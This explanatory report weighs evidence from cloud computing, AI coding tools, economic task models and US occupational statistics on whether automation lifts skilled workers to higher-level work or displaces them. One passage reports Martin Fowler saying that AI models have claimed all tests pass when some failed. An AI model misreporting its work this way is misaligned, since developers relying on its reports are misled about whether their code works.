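# Does Automation Move Skilled Workers Up a Layer of Abstraction or Replace Them? Evidence from Cloud Computing and AI Coding Tools

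## What "moving up a layer of abstraction" means, and how it differs from replacement

When a tool takes over part of a skilled job, the people who did that part may move to higher-level work, such as deciding, designing and checking, or lose the work. People in computing call the first outcome moving up a layer of abstraction. A layer of abstraction is a level at which someone can build or run a system without handling the details beneath it. The phrase is now common in arguments about artificial intelligence, but the question of whether workers move up or lose work is older. Systems administrators, who install, configure and maintain an organisation's servers and networks, faced it when their employers took up cloud computing, renting computing power, storage and software over the internet instead of owning and running the machines.

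*Cloud Migration* (Khajeh-Hosseini, Greenwood and Sommerville, 2010) studied a British firm of about 30 people that was considering a move to the cloud in the summer of 2009. The firm ran a monitoring system for an oil and gas company on two servers and a tape drive in its own small data centre. Renting comparable machines from Amazon would have cost 37% less over five years. Of the 218 support calls the firm had recorded since 2005, 45 concerned the infrastructure. Of these, 38 were about backups (faulty tapes, failed runs and loose cables), five about the network and two about power cuts. After a move, Amazon would have been responsible for fixing those problems.

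About a fifth of the calls might go away. The researchers interviewed six of the staff and found both possible benefits and harms for the people doing the work. Support engineers could stop swapping tapes and learn cloud administration, a skill other employers wanted, but there were also fears of less satisfying work and a smaller department. On balance, the move looked good for the more junior support staff and bad for the support engineers and the technical manager. These were expectations about a move that had not happened yet, at one small firm, but they cover most of the possible outcomes.

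There are three possible outcomes. The administrator may move up to designing and automating rented systems. The higher-level work may exist but go to someone else, perhaps a software developer who now also runs what the team builds. Or the work may disappear from the customer's firm because the provider does it for thousands of customers, and nothing replaces it.

Industry accounts include all three. Becker's Hospital Review asked six hospital IT executives where data-centre employees go after a cloud move. Rich Rogers of Prisma Health said that some engineers had joined the cloud team while others stayed with the older systems on a thinner team, and that total headcount had hardly changed. Darrell Bodnar of North County Healthcare was sure that some older IT functions would shrink, but expected plenty of other work for people willing to adapt. Executives have reasons to describe a reorganisation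 favourably, and the article did not include the engineers' own accounts. *What the History of SysAdmin Roles Tells Us about AI's Impact*, a trade commentary in TechNative, says that many companies stopped hiring systems administrators altogether and hired cloud administrators and DevOps engineers instead. DevOps is a way of working in which developers also deploy and operate their software, largely through automated scripts. This change in hiring does not show whether the existing administrators moved into the new jobs.

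### Tasks, occupations and people

A task is one piece of work, such as patching a server. An occupation is the set of tasks that a job title covers. A good deal of confusion about automation comes from using evidence about tasks, occupations, or individual workers to draw conclusions about one of the others.

Employment in a field can grow even as most of its original workers leave it. Suppose a city has 100 systems administrators, and ten years later it has 120 cloud engineers doing the successor job. Employment has grown by 20%, but if only 40 of the engineers are former administrators and the other 80 came from universities and software teams, then 60 of the original 100 are no longer in the field. Some of those 60 retired or left by choice and others were forced out, but the employment total is the same in either case.

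The opposite error is also possible. When an administrator becomes a "DevOps engineer" at the same desk, one worker moves from a shrinking statistical category to a growing one, and a reader who looked only at the shrinking category would count a lost job. US statistics separate computer programmers, who mainly write code to a design, from software developers, who also analyse needs and design the software. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) notes that the programmer title has been in decline for decades while developer employment has reached a record. Only records of individual careers can show whether the programmers became developers in the same way.

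Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, gives an example from law. If AI makes legal services cheaper and clients buy many more of them, the partners of large firms do well, but the first-year associates who lose their document review work may not.

### From machine code to coding agents

Machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes directly, is the lowest layer. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called it a needlessly risky interface because it has almost no redundancy. An instruction with one wrong digit is often still valid, so the processor executes it. Assembly language replaced the numbers with short names. High-level languages such as FORTRAN (1957) and COBOL (1959) let people write something closer to a formula or a business rule, which a program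 called a compiler translated into machine code. Many silly mistakes then produced an error message instead of a wrong answer.

Programmers could then mostly ignore the level below. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* points out that when a program misbehaves, the programmer is much more likely to have misread the language's rules than to have found a fault in the compiler. The programmer therefore looks for the problem in the source code, and hardly anyone needs to read the machine code.

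Cloud services apply the same idea to the machines themselves. The firm in the 2009 study would have rented bare virtual servers and kept managing Windows and the database. With a managed database, one layer higher, the provider also handles patching and backups. Administrators also began to describe whole collections of servers in scripts, and according to TechNative, employers who had given one person a dozen servers to manage came to expect hundreds. For employers, moving up a layer therefore means needing far fewer people per server. Whether they also need fewer people in total depends on how much demand for servers grows.

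Dijkstra described both outcomes in his 1972 Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*. He observed that machines had become more than a thousand times more powerful and that society's ambitions for them had grown in proportion. He expected better tools to free programmers for problems that were then beyond them. He also considered the objection that average programmers would not be clever enough for the new methods. He thought the change would happen anyway, because more effective colleagues were likely to displace them.

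AI coding tools come in two main forms, both built on large language models (LLMs). Autocomplete suggests code as a person types. A coding agent takes an instruction and then writes, runs and edits code over many steps. In August 2025, Fowler (2025) wrote in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development* that he believed the vast majority of use was still "fancy auto-complete", though the people he knew who got the most out of LLMs let them read and edit files directly. In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) described supervised work with agents as the norm in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*.

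The agents are good enough that people who cannot program use them to build software. In *Management as AI superpower*, published in One Useful Thing, business school professor Ethan Mollick describes a University of Pennsylvania class that gave executive MBA students four days to create a startup. Few had ever coded, but most ended up with a prototype whose core feature worked. According to *We are all Product Engineers now* (Voss, 2026), the best models went from roughly 50% to roughly 95% in two years on benchmarks that ask an agent to fix real bugs in real projects, and researchers had to build harder tests. In September 2026, Voss considered agents very good at writing code but still mediocre at reviewing, testing, deploying and monitoring it, and saw no structural reason for them to stay mediocre. Deciding what to build looked to Voss like the most durable part of the job.

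### Three positions on what AI does to the work

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, holds that developers' work moves up a layer and that there is more of it. Demand for software has grown faster than the output of each developer for decades, so the number of developers has risen through cloud computing, DevOps and now three years of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar forecast by examining the tasks that make up the job. In their account, AI has compressed the writing of code, while people still decide what to build and answer for what they deliver. As AI becomes able to make some of those decisions, the value of human judgement "migrates upward". They compare the future engineer to a crane operator because the agent does the heavy lifting while the human keeps it under control.

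Both forecasts give individual workers little assurance. Bessen expects workers to face difficult moves into new roles, and thinks an occupation could lose many jobs if its customers would not buy much more at a lower price. Narayanan and Kapoor say that healthy total demand will not protect individual engineers, and leave open whether today's engineers will fill the new roles.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known version of the opposing view. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. His argument depends on whether AI complements workers, by making their remaining tasks more valuable, or substitutes for them, by doing tasks in their place. Anthropic's research at the time showed people using AI mainly as a complement,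 but Amodei expected companies to shift towards substitution, perhaps within a couple of years. In Axios' account, employers first stop opening new posts, then stop refilling vacant ones, and then replace existing staff.

Amodei's forecast runs to May 2030, so it is too early to call it wrong, but it has not had much support so far. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, had found no material rise in US unemployment from AI. Amodei has also changed his emphasis. Lichtenberg quotes him in May 2026 saying that once AI does 90% of a job, the other 10% expands until it is all that people do, and each of them becomes about ten times as productive. That is close to Bessen's view. But Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, and that an economy under unusual strain may behave strangely.

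Others think experienced people move up while beginners are shut out. In Voss's account, a senior developer used to give a junior a well-specified ticket (a small written work order) and review the mediocre code the junior produced. After about a decade of this, the junior had absorbed enough judgement to be a senior. Agents now do the work in those tickets. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) cites work by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that is consistent with this view. It found that employment fell notably among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

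These positions conflict less than they seem to, because their holders are often counting different things. Bessen counts employment in a whole occupation, while Voss splits it by seniority. Developer employment can be at a record high even if 23-year-olds can't get hired. Amodei and Voss agree about which workers are displaced first but disagree about whether displacement will spread to others.

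### Is a prompt a layer of abstraction at all?

Much of the optimism about AI is based on history. Each earlier layer of abstraction hid some tedious work, and the number of programmers grew. That history is a guide to AI only if AI is the same kind of thing as those layers, and some programmers think it isn't.

They cite Dijkstra, who said in 1972 that the purpose of abstraction is not to be vague but to create "a new semantic level in which ...". Seemann argues in *Is AI the next layer of abstraction?* (November 2026) that a level can be precise only if the translation from it to the level below is well-defined and deterministic. Compilers meet both conditions, except where the specifications of languages such as C leave some behaviour open. Prompting a model in ordinary words meets neither, because no rule fixes which program a given sentence should produce, and the same prompt often gives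 different code the second time. Martin Fowler, quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, had already drawn the same contrast. He could compile a FORTRAN function a hundred times and get exactly the same bugs, whereas storing a prompt does not store the behaviour. Seemann does grant that AI qualifies as a layer if a layer is just anything that lets people do more with less.

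*But LLMs are not deterministic!* answers that engineers build reliable systems out of unreliable parts all the time. It lists caches, garbage collection and multi-threading as sources of unpredictability that programmers already manage, and recommends clear specifications, tests and feedback loops for AI as well. The examples are weaker than the principle, since a cache miss usually slows a program without changing what it computes. Tests are a better answer, but only a partial one because, as Dijkstra said in the same lecture, they can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

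Determinism seems the less important half of Seemann's test. Even if a vendor made a model return identical code for identical prompts, the translation from prompt to code would still be undefined. For example, a request for a list of customers sorted by name doesn't specify whether to sort by family name or where to put É. A programmer has to settle these questions in the code, but someone who writes only that prompt leaves them to the model and may never learn that there was a choice. Dijkstra complained that native languages make it easy to produce "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

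Another reply accepts all of this and points out that people have always delegated work to other people this way. A manager who asks a developer for a feature doesn't get a well-defined translation either, and two developers would write two different programs. Mollick observes that every field has invented paperwork for this problem: requirements documents in software, shot lists in film, design intent documents in architecture, and five-paragraph orders in the Marines. He describes them all as "attempts to get what's in one person's head into someone else's actions" and finds that they work remarkably well as prompts. Thudfactor's *With AI, are we automating?* also argues that people who use these models are delegating, and warns that they do it badly when they believe they are automating.

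This seems right, and it changes what workers have to do when they "move up". People who delegate to an AI agent have to check its work, whereas programmers don't check a compiler's output line by line. Mollick gives a rough estimate of the time involved. If a task takes a person B hours, an AI attempt succeeds with probability p, and prompting and checking take C hours, then trying the AI first and redoing its failures by hand takes C + (1 − p)B hours on average. In a test of professional tasks that took experts about seven hours, checking took about one, and judges rated the work of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, as good as or better than the expert's 72% of the time. Checking and redoing would then take 1 + 0.28 × 7, or about three hours. Mollick puts the average saving at three hours once prompting is included. If p rose to 95%, the total would fall to about 1.35 hours, including one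 hour of checking. As agents improve, judging their output becomes a larger share of the remaining human work, unless people come to trust them enough to stop checking.

AI coding tools still need checking. Fowler says models have told him that all the tests pass when some fail, and suggests that a junior colleague who did this would soon be in trouble with human resources. Expertise also matters in Mollick's calculation, because experts write better instructions and spot errors faster. The administrator whose backups moved to Amazon could forget how a tape drive works, but a developer who hands the coding to an agent still has to be able to read the code. Until now, people have mostly learned to do that by writing code themselves.

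## What economic theory says decides the outcome

Most economists who study automation treat production as a list of tasks, each of which a worker or a machine can do. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the best-known version, the task model, in which automation moves a task from workers to machines. This has two opposing effects on wages. In the displacement effect, which Autor and Thompson (2025) describe in *Expertise*, people who did the task lose part of their share of output, which on its own lowers their wages. In the productivity effect, the machine does the task more cheaply, so output grows and the tasks people still do become more valuable. Overall, wages can rise or fall. A tool only slightly cheaper than the worker is the worst case for wages, because it takes over the whole task but adds hardly any output.

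The task model also allows for new tasks, meaning work that did not exist before. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, find that new work offsets displacement partly by creating new kinds of expertise, which earn a premium. They trace new work to surges in demand at particular places and times. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the study, *What makes new work different from more work?*, gives the example of factories built during the Second World War, which seem to have helped local workers move into better-paid, more expert jobs.

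This favors workers hoping to move up a layer, since cloud administration was new work in this sense. But Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that new tasks involve new basic operations. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task humans can.) They break "prompt engineering" into defining a desired output, writing a prompt, reading the result, evaluating it and deciding whether to try again. People did all of these things long before generative AI. If they are right, new jobs protect workers only while machines can't do some of these basic operations, and an AI that could do all of them could do a new job as soon as it was created.

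### How much more people would buy

The productivity effect depends heavily on customers. Suppose each developer produces 1 + g times as much software as before, labour is the only cost, pay stays the same, and competition makes sellers pass the whole saving on to buyers. The price then falls to 1/(1 + g) of its old level. Let e be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If e is constant, buyers take (1 + g)^e times as much software. Each unit needs only 1/(1 + g) as much labour, so employment changes by a factor of

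(1 + g)^e ÷ (1 + g) = (1 + g)^(e − 1)

If productivity rises by 50%, the price falls by a third. At e = 1.5, buyers then buy 84% more software and employment rises by about 22%. At e = 0.5, they buy only 22% more and employment falls by about 18%. At e = 1, the extra sales exactly offset the saved labour, so employment stays the same.

When e is above 1, people use more of a resource in total because each unit goes further. This is Jevons' paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who in 1865 linked more efficient steam engines to rising coal consumption. Here the resource is developers' time. Jevons' paradox and the substitution of machines for labour are compatible, although Kent Beck, a programmer and author, presents them as contradictory answers from economics. Both are part of one exponent, in which substitution contributes the −1 and growth in demand contributes the e.

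The outcome also depends on how much of the saving sellers pass on to buyers. If sellers kept part of it as profit and cut the price by 18% instead of 33%, employment would fall by about 10% even at e = 1.5. Buyers may also put off paying for a program if they expect it to be cheaper next year. Beck raises this problem but argues that people stop waiting once trying an idea costs almost nothing. That seems plausible for prototypes but less obvious for a bank that is thinking of replacing its payment system.

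Narayanan and Kapoor think e is above 1 for software, and they contrast software with farming. People can eat only so much, so farms needed far fewer workers once they mechanised. But the amount of software in the world has grown about a millionfold, and a modern car runs on roughly a hundred million lines of code. Bessen's argument relies on the fact that software output has long grown faster than output per developer.

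That record is encouraging, but it doesn't measure e. Bessen attributes the growth in demand to better quality and new products as well as lower prices, and some of it would probably have happened even at constant prices as incomes rose and computers spread. The response to price alone could therefore be much weaker than the growth in output suggests. It can also change, as it did for cloth once people had enough clothes. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that consumer apps already compete for a fairly fixed amount of attention, but they see much more room for growth in the software that companies use to run their own operations.

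### Bottlenecks

How large g can get depends on the stages of work that AI does not speed up. Someone has to review code, fit it into a larger system and release it, and any of these stages can become a bottleneck that limits total output however fast the others become.

Economists often represent this with a CES production function (the letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution). Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it. Output is

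Y = [θC^ρ + (1 − θ)H^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight on code and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate σ at 0.25 from the records of more than 100,000 developers, so ρ is −3. If the two inputs have equal weights and start at one unit each, output is also one. As code alone grows without limit, C^(−3) shrinks to zero and output approaches (1/2)^(−1/3) = 2^(1/3), or about 1.26.

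Unlimited free code would therefore raise output by only about 26%, and just doubling the code would raise it by 21%. The equal weights are an illustration, and with a weight of 0.8 on code the limit would be 71%. Demirer and colleagues model software as a chain that runs from lines of code through files, commits and pull requests to projects and releases, and each stage reduces the gain. With two human stages after the coding, each with equal weights, the limit falls from 26% to 10%.

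These limits hold only while human effort stays fixed. Demirer and colleagues assume this to keep the mathematics manageable and call it a significant simplification. In practice, a developer who no longer writes code can spend the time on review. If that doubles H, the limit also doubles, to about 2.5 times the original output. In the model, moving up a layer means making this shift from writing code to review. The incentive to do so is strong because, once code is unlimited, an extra hour of review adds about 2.5 times as much output as it did before.

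AI can also loosen the limit by helping with the human stage. A tool that lets each reviewer get through twice as much work has the same effect as doubling the number of reviewers. Demirer and colleagues model an agent's usable output as the smaller of the amount it produces and φ times the hours people spend reviewing it. As agents make fewer mistakes, φ rises and each hour of review covers more work. If the output needs no review, φ is infinite and review no longer limits output. They also show that a tool adds more to final output the later it enters the chain, because fewer stages remain that could reduce the gain. An agent that prepares whole pull requests can therefore raise final output more than an autocomplete tool that speeds up typing by a larger factor.

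Bottlenecks reduce both potential job losses and potential job gains. If AI can raise output per developer by at most 26%, the demand formula gives a loss of about 11% of jobs at e = 0.5 and a gain of about 12% at e = 1.5. A forecaster who expects AI to clear the bottlenecks should expect much larger changes, and needs to be much surer about e.

### Which tasks the tool removes

Both calculations treat workers as interchangeable. Autor and Thompson drop that assumption, and in their model the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes. Workers must be able to do every task in their occupation that has not been automated, so the hardest remaining task limits who can enter. Automating the easy tasks raises output and pay for the people who can do the rest, but leaves fewer jobs in the occupation for everyone else. If the hardest tasks are automated instead, more people qualify and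 enter the occupation, and pay falls. Thompson's example in MIT Sloan is the taxi driver, whose detailed knowledge of local streets used to be an advantage.

Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but this was the easier part of the accounting job and the harder part of the inventory job. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their number in the US fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as checking prices and compiling inventories, and kept the counting and stocking. Over the same period, their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

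Autor and Thompson then tested the idea on 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared, and scored each task's expertise by how rare and specialised its words were. Proofreaders, for example, lost the simple task of placing proof and copy side by side, while dispatchers lost the expert task of rerouting telegraph circuits. Losing inexpert tasks was associated with higher pay and lower employment, and losing expert tasks with lower pay and higher employment. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew, and those that lost tasks shrank.

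One reason for caution in applying this to software is how the method scores expertise. Managers' tasks get low scores because their descriptions use vague, ordinary words such as "improve efficiency", even though the jobs pay well. Work at a higher layer, such as deciding what to build, is often described in similar words, so the method may understate how much expertise it takes. Autor and Thompson suspect that the problem matters less for changes within an occupation.

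The other is that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because clients needed only so much accounting and each clerk could now do more of it. Autor and Thompson call this plausible, though their model rules it out by assuming that demand is elastic. The difference matters a lot for policy, because training more people helps if too few qualify for the harder job, but if demand has run out, there won't be jobs for the people trained.

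Whether coding is an easy task or an expert one depends on the worker's job. For a senior developer who mostly designs systems, writing code may be the easier part, and automating it should raise the value of the remaining work. For someone whose main skill is turning a specification into working code, coding is the expert part. The model also assumes that each worker's expertise is fixed, so nobody can learn the harder task. Under that assumption, automation always raises total output and leaves someone worse off.

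### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast for software engineers on bottlenecks. They divide the work into deciding what to build, executing the design and code, and delivering a product that someone has tested and will maintain. AI has compressed the middle layer. The other two remain, and they think better AI alone will not remove these layers or the understanding of the code and business that both require.

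Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that writing code was never the main constraint. They cite a 2019 review of earlier studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, a range too wide to settle the question. If coding takes a share s of working time and that time falls to zero, output per hour rises to 1/(1 − s) times its earlier level. That is a gain of about 10% if the share is 9%, but if it is 61%, output per hour rises to more than two and a half times its earlier level. Narayanan and Kapoor believe most of the reduction in coding time has already happened, so even instant and perfect execution would change little from here.

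Narayanan and Kapoor expect the outer layers, deciding and delivery, to last. Deciding means weighing users' needs, the market, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. AI will take over some of these decisions, but every competitor can delegate the same ones, so they stop giving anyone an advantage and people compete on the decisions that remain. Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex. Delivery lasts because someone has to answer for the product. Today's agents are too unreliable for important code to be released unchecked, and if that changes, society can still use law and professional norms to keep people accountable.

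One objection is that agents will spread outwards from the middle of the development cycle. In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Laurie Voss accepts this for most of the cycle, expecting agents to take over review and maintenance soon, and then deployment and scaling. The best models scored only about 59% on the newer, harder bug-fixing benchmarks as of September 2026, but Voss points out how quickly they had improved on the older ones. The only work that may be safe is deciding what to build, defining what counts as good, and making the product a pleasure to use, and Voss considers the last of these the least secure.

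Voss still expects plenty of work for developers, on the assumption that demand for software has no practical limit. Dentists, schools and government departments have terrible websites because they can't afford better ones, and many small businesses run on a spreadsheet and a group chat. This is decent evidence of demand at lower prices. Voss's other argument, that developers would not earn so much if demand were limited, is weaker. High pay shows that developers are scarce at today's software prices, but we can infer little from it about how much software people would buy at a tenth of the price.

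An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on this assumption. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work: 60 to write the code, 30 to review, test and run it, and 10 to decide what it should be. If agents take over the first 60 hours, each human hour produces two and a half times as much. If they also take over the next 30, each human hour produces ten times as much, and customers must buy ten times as many products to keep the same number of developers employed. With full pass-through, employment would roughly triple at e = 1.5 and fall by 68% at e = 0.5. If agents took over the last 10 hours as well, more demand would create no developer jobs. Bessen also says that production without human labour would end the growth in software jobs.

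Voss's forecast therefore requires unlimited demand, and also that humans still do the deciding and that it keeps taking up hours for each new product. Even then, the dentist might make the decisions rather than a professional. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is unlikely. FORTRAN, COBOL and the database language SQL all raised hopes that people outside the profession would write their own software, but that never happened, because the barrier was judgement and not syntax. The precedent applies less well to agents, whose users don't have to write exact code as users of those languages did. But a dentist who can describe a booking system may still be unable to tell whether it exposes patients' records, which leaves some work for a professional.

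The argument from accountability has a different weakness. The law can require a person to answer for a product without specifying how much time they must spend on it. If one engineer can responsibly approve what ten used to write, accountability saves one job out of ten. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that answering for a system requires understanding it, which takes time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds a reason to spend that time: when firms deploy more agents without enough human checking, some of what they count as output is "counterfeit utility" that damages the economy's capital. It concludes that the real limit on growth is the cost of human verification, not the cost of automation.

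That is a reason for firms to keep checking, but competition may still push them to check less. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that current law reserves some roles, such as judges and company officers, for humans, but predicts that several of the barriers to replacing human workers will weaken as AI improves and society adapts. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that some engineers will remain in charge, but they offer much less support for any particular number.

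### If AI can do all the essential work

Korinek and Suh's model includes a version of the claim that there is no ceiling to human decisions. It ranks tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do the tasks below a frontier, which rises as computers improve. If task complexity has no maximum, and enough tasks lie far above the frontier, people always have enough work and wages can rise forever. But human brains have finite computing capacity. If that limits the complexity of the tasks people can do, the frontier eventually passes that limit and wages collapse.

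A task at a higher layer of abstraction doesn't always take more computation. Korinek and Suh point out that adding two numbers takes a computer a single operation, while walking over uneven ground, which feels effortless to a person, takes a great many. So a worker who moves up a layer doesn't necessarily move away from the automation frontier.

Wages can also collapse before AI can do everything. In the basic model, workers and machines are equally productive at any task both can do, so labour stays scarce as long as each task that only people can do has fewer workers than each automated task has machines. With three units of capital per unit of labour, labour is scarce until machines can do 75% of tasks. Beyond that point, people crowd into the remaining tasks and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. More investment can restore the scarcity by raising the threshold,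 which reaches 90% with nine units of capital per unit of labour. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. In one of their simulations, wages collapse after a burst of automation and recover only after investment catches up.

Korinek and Suh also consider a society that chooses to reserve some jobs for humans, such as priest and judge. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that law and norms can preserve human work, though slowing automation reduces output by a growing share. When workers differ in skill, the gains can go to an ever smaller group of superstars while most people's labour loses much of its value.

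Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, advancing science and making decisions, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which does not. In this economy, machines eventually take over all bottleneck work, because of the same arithmetic that limited the gain from unlimited code to 26%. As long as only people do one essential stage, more computing power elsewhere adds almost nothing, so its most valuable use is to automate that stage. A bottleneck therefore protects the workers in it but also makes automating their work more profitable.

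People in this economy still have jobs and earn wages, because the work they do frees computing power for other uses. But no one earns more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Output keeps growing while that limit stays fixed, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Even so, Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and earn more. The proof does not hold if the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for land or other scarce resources.

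Restrepo's result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two use different baselines. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy without computing power, while Korinek and Suh measure the fall from a peak at which plentiful machines had made labour scarce. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages after full automation fall to what workers would earn with no machines, which still meets Restrepo's guarantee. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out a fall from a developer's current salary.

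Restrepo's account of the transition also allows for such falls. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes worthwhile, and wages move gradually. If computing power is plentiful but know-how is scarce, firms automate a task as soon as someone works out how. Workers whose tasks can't yet be automated can then earn large premiums for a while, but their pay drops suddenly when the last of those tasks is automated. When a developer's pay rises because review has become the bottleneck, the rise alone doesn't show whether the developer has moved up for good or is earning a temporary premium.

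## Computing occupations during the move to the cloud

Amazon began renting out storage and virtual servers in 2006, so systems administrators have had about twenty years to move up a layer of abstraction or lose the work. Programmers have had AI coding tools for about five years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has job counts by occupation for most of the period since 2006, including counts for administrators and for the architects and developers who work a layer above them.

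### What the cloud took over

Before the cloud, buying and installing servers was the most physical part of an administrator's job. The administrator estimated what a new application would need, ordered the machines, waited for delivery, bolted them into racks, cabled them and installed an operating system. With a cloud service, the same person picks a size from a menu or runs a script, and a virtual server is ready within minutes. People still rack machines, but they work for the cloud provider and do it for thousands of customers at once.

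The move to the cloud changed the work of capacity planning more than it reduced it. Suppose an online shop needs 10 servers for most of the year and 40 in December. If it owns its machines, it has to buy 40 and leave 30 idle for eleven months. If it rents, it pays for 150 server-months a year instead of 480, so renting is cheaper as long as a rented server costs less than 3.2 times as much per month as an owned one. The shop no longer has to guess the December peak a year ahead, but someone has to check that the extra 30 servers are shut down afterward.

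Who installs security patches depends on how much the customer rents. For a bare virtual server, the provider patches the physical machine and the software that divides it into virtual ones, and the customer patches the operating system and everything above it. For a finished application that staff use through a browser, the provider patches everything, which can eliminate a whole job. TechRadar's *Is there a big gloomy cloud over the IT job market?* gives the example of a company that rents its business management software and may no longer need an in-house manager for it.

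Cloud backup removes the need for the tapes that the British firm in the 2009 study had so much trouble with. Somebody still has to decide what to keep and for how long, and to check occasionally that the copies can be restored. Database upkeep is similarly split between the provider and the customer. The provider installs, patches and copies a managed database, and switches to a spare machine if the main one fails. The customer's staff still have to decide how to organise the data and find out why a report takes forty minutes to run.

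Cloud providers mostly took over the work that is the same for every customer and left the work that depends on the particular business. Much of an administrator's job is the second kind. Renting a server does little to reduce several of the duties currently listed in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Network and Computer Systems Administrators*, including adding users and setting their permissions, training them, advising on purchases and diagnosing the problems they report.

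### The work the cloud created

Cloud architects choose among a provider's services and fit them together. They decide, for example, whether an application should run on virtual servers or managed services, and whether it should keep running if one of the provider's sites fails. Administrators made similar decisions about their own equipment, but they had fewer options, and changing a decision cost more.

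Infrastructure as code was a bigger change in daily work. Administrators used to set up each server by typing commands or clicking through menus. Now they can write a file that lists what should exist, such as four web servers, a load balancer to share traffic among them, and a database. A program compares the file with what is running, and creates, changes or deletes machines until the two match. Colleagues can review the file before anyone applies it, and can reuse it to build a copy of the system for testing. Infrastructure as code comes close to a layer of abstraction in Seemann's strict sense, because the file is in a language with exact rules. It is also a form of programming, so software developers could do it as easily as administrators, and often more easily.

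Site reliability engineering takes this further. IDC's *Widespread Adoption of Cloud Computing and Modern Development Technologies* (2023), a press release from a market-research firm, defines it as the work of software engineers who write scripts to automate maintenance and support, fix operational bugs and remove routine manual work. Teams often set a target for the share of time a service must be available. A target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and a team that has used up that time may hold back new releases until the service is more stable. IDC also lists platform engineering, in which a team builds tools that let developers deploy their software without asking operations staff.

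The work of controlling costs grew because the cloud made it easier to spend money. When a company buys a server, a manager approves the purchase, and the server then costs roughly the same whether or not anyone uses it. A rented server costs money every hour it runs, and any developer with the right permissions can start one.

Security changed for a similar reason. A private data centre is locked and has few connections to the internet, but one wrong setting in a cloud account can expose a company's files to anyone. *The Impact of Cloud Computing on IT Security Skills and Roles*, a thesis that used interviews, surveys and documents to study a single case, found that security staff needed new technical skills and that employers were changing or ending many traditional roles because rented systems did not need the same internal staff. The thesis presents these findings as hypotheses for others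 to test.

Korinek and Suh's doubt about new tasks applies to some of this work. Cost control is mostly capacity planning with spending billed monthly, and administrators have long set permissions. Infrastructure as code is a stronger example of a new task, because an administrator who was good with hardware but had never programmed had to learn a quite different skill to do it.

### Six occupations from 2006 to 2025

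The table uses four rounds of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers: *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2006* (2007), *May 2015 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, *May 2019 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, and *Occupational Employment and Wages — May 2025* (2026). All the figures are estimates of jobs that existed, and they leave out the self-employed.

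| Occupation | May 2006 | May 2015 | May 2019 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems administrators | 289,520 | 374,480 | 354,450 | 314,340 |
| Database administrators and architects | 109,840 (administrators only) | 113,770 (administrators only) | 125,460 | 137,130 |
| Network architects | no separate count | 146,600 | 152,420 | 179,740 |
| Information security analysts | no separate count | 88,880 | 125,570 | 190,650 |
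| Computer programmers | 396,020 | 289,420 | 199,540 | 92,230 |
| Software developers | 801,580 | 1,138,480 | 1,406,870 (with testers) | 1,687,890 (1,874,630 with testers) |

Some of these changes come from new categories rather than new jobs. In 2006, BLS had no category for network architects or security analysts. The closest was "network systems and data communications analysts", with 203,710 jobs, and the codes introduced in 2010 replaced it with narrower occupations. BLS classified developers as "software engineers" in 2006 and split them into two categories, which the table adds together.

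The 2018 codes caused the worst break. In the May 2019 table, BLS combined developers with software testers, and database administrators with database architects. By 2025 it counted all four separately. Database administrators and architects together numbered 137,130 in 2025, more than the 109,840 administrators counted in 2006. The rows for administrators alone show an apparent fall of 36%, to 69,990, but the 2025 figure leaves out the 67,140 architects, who had no row of their own in 2006.

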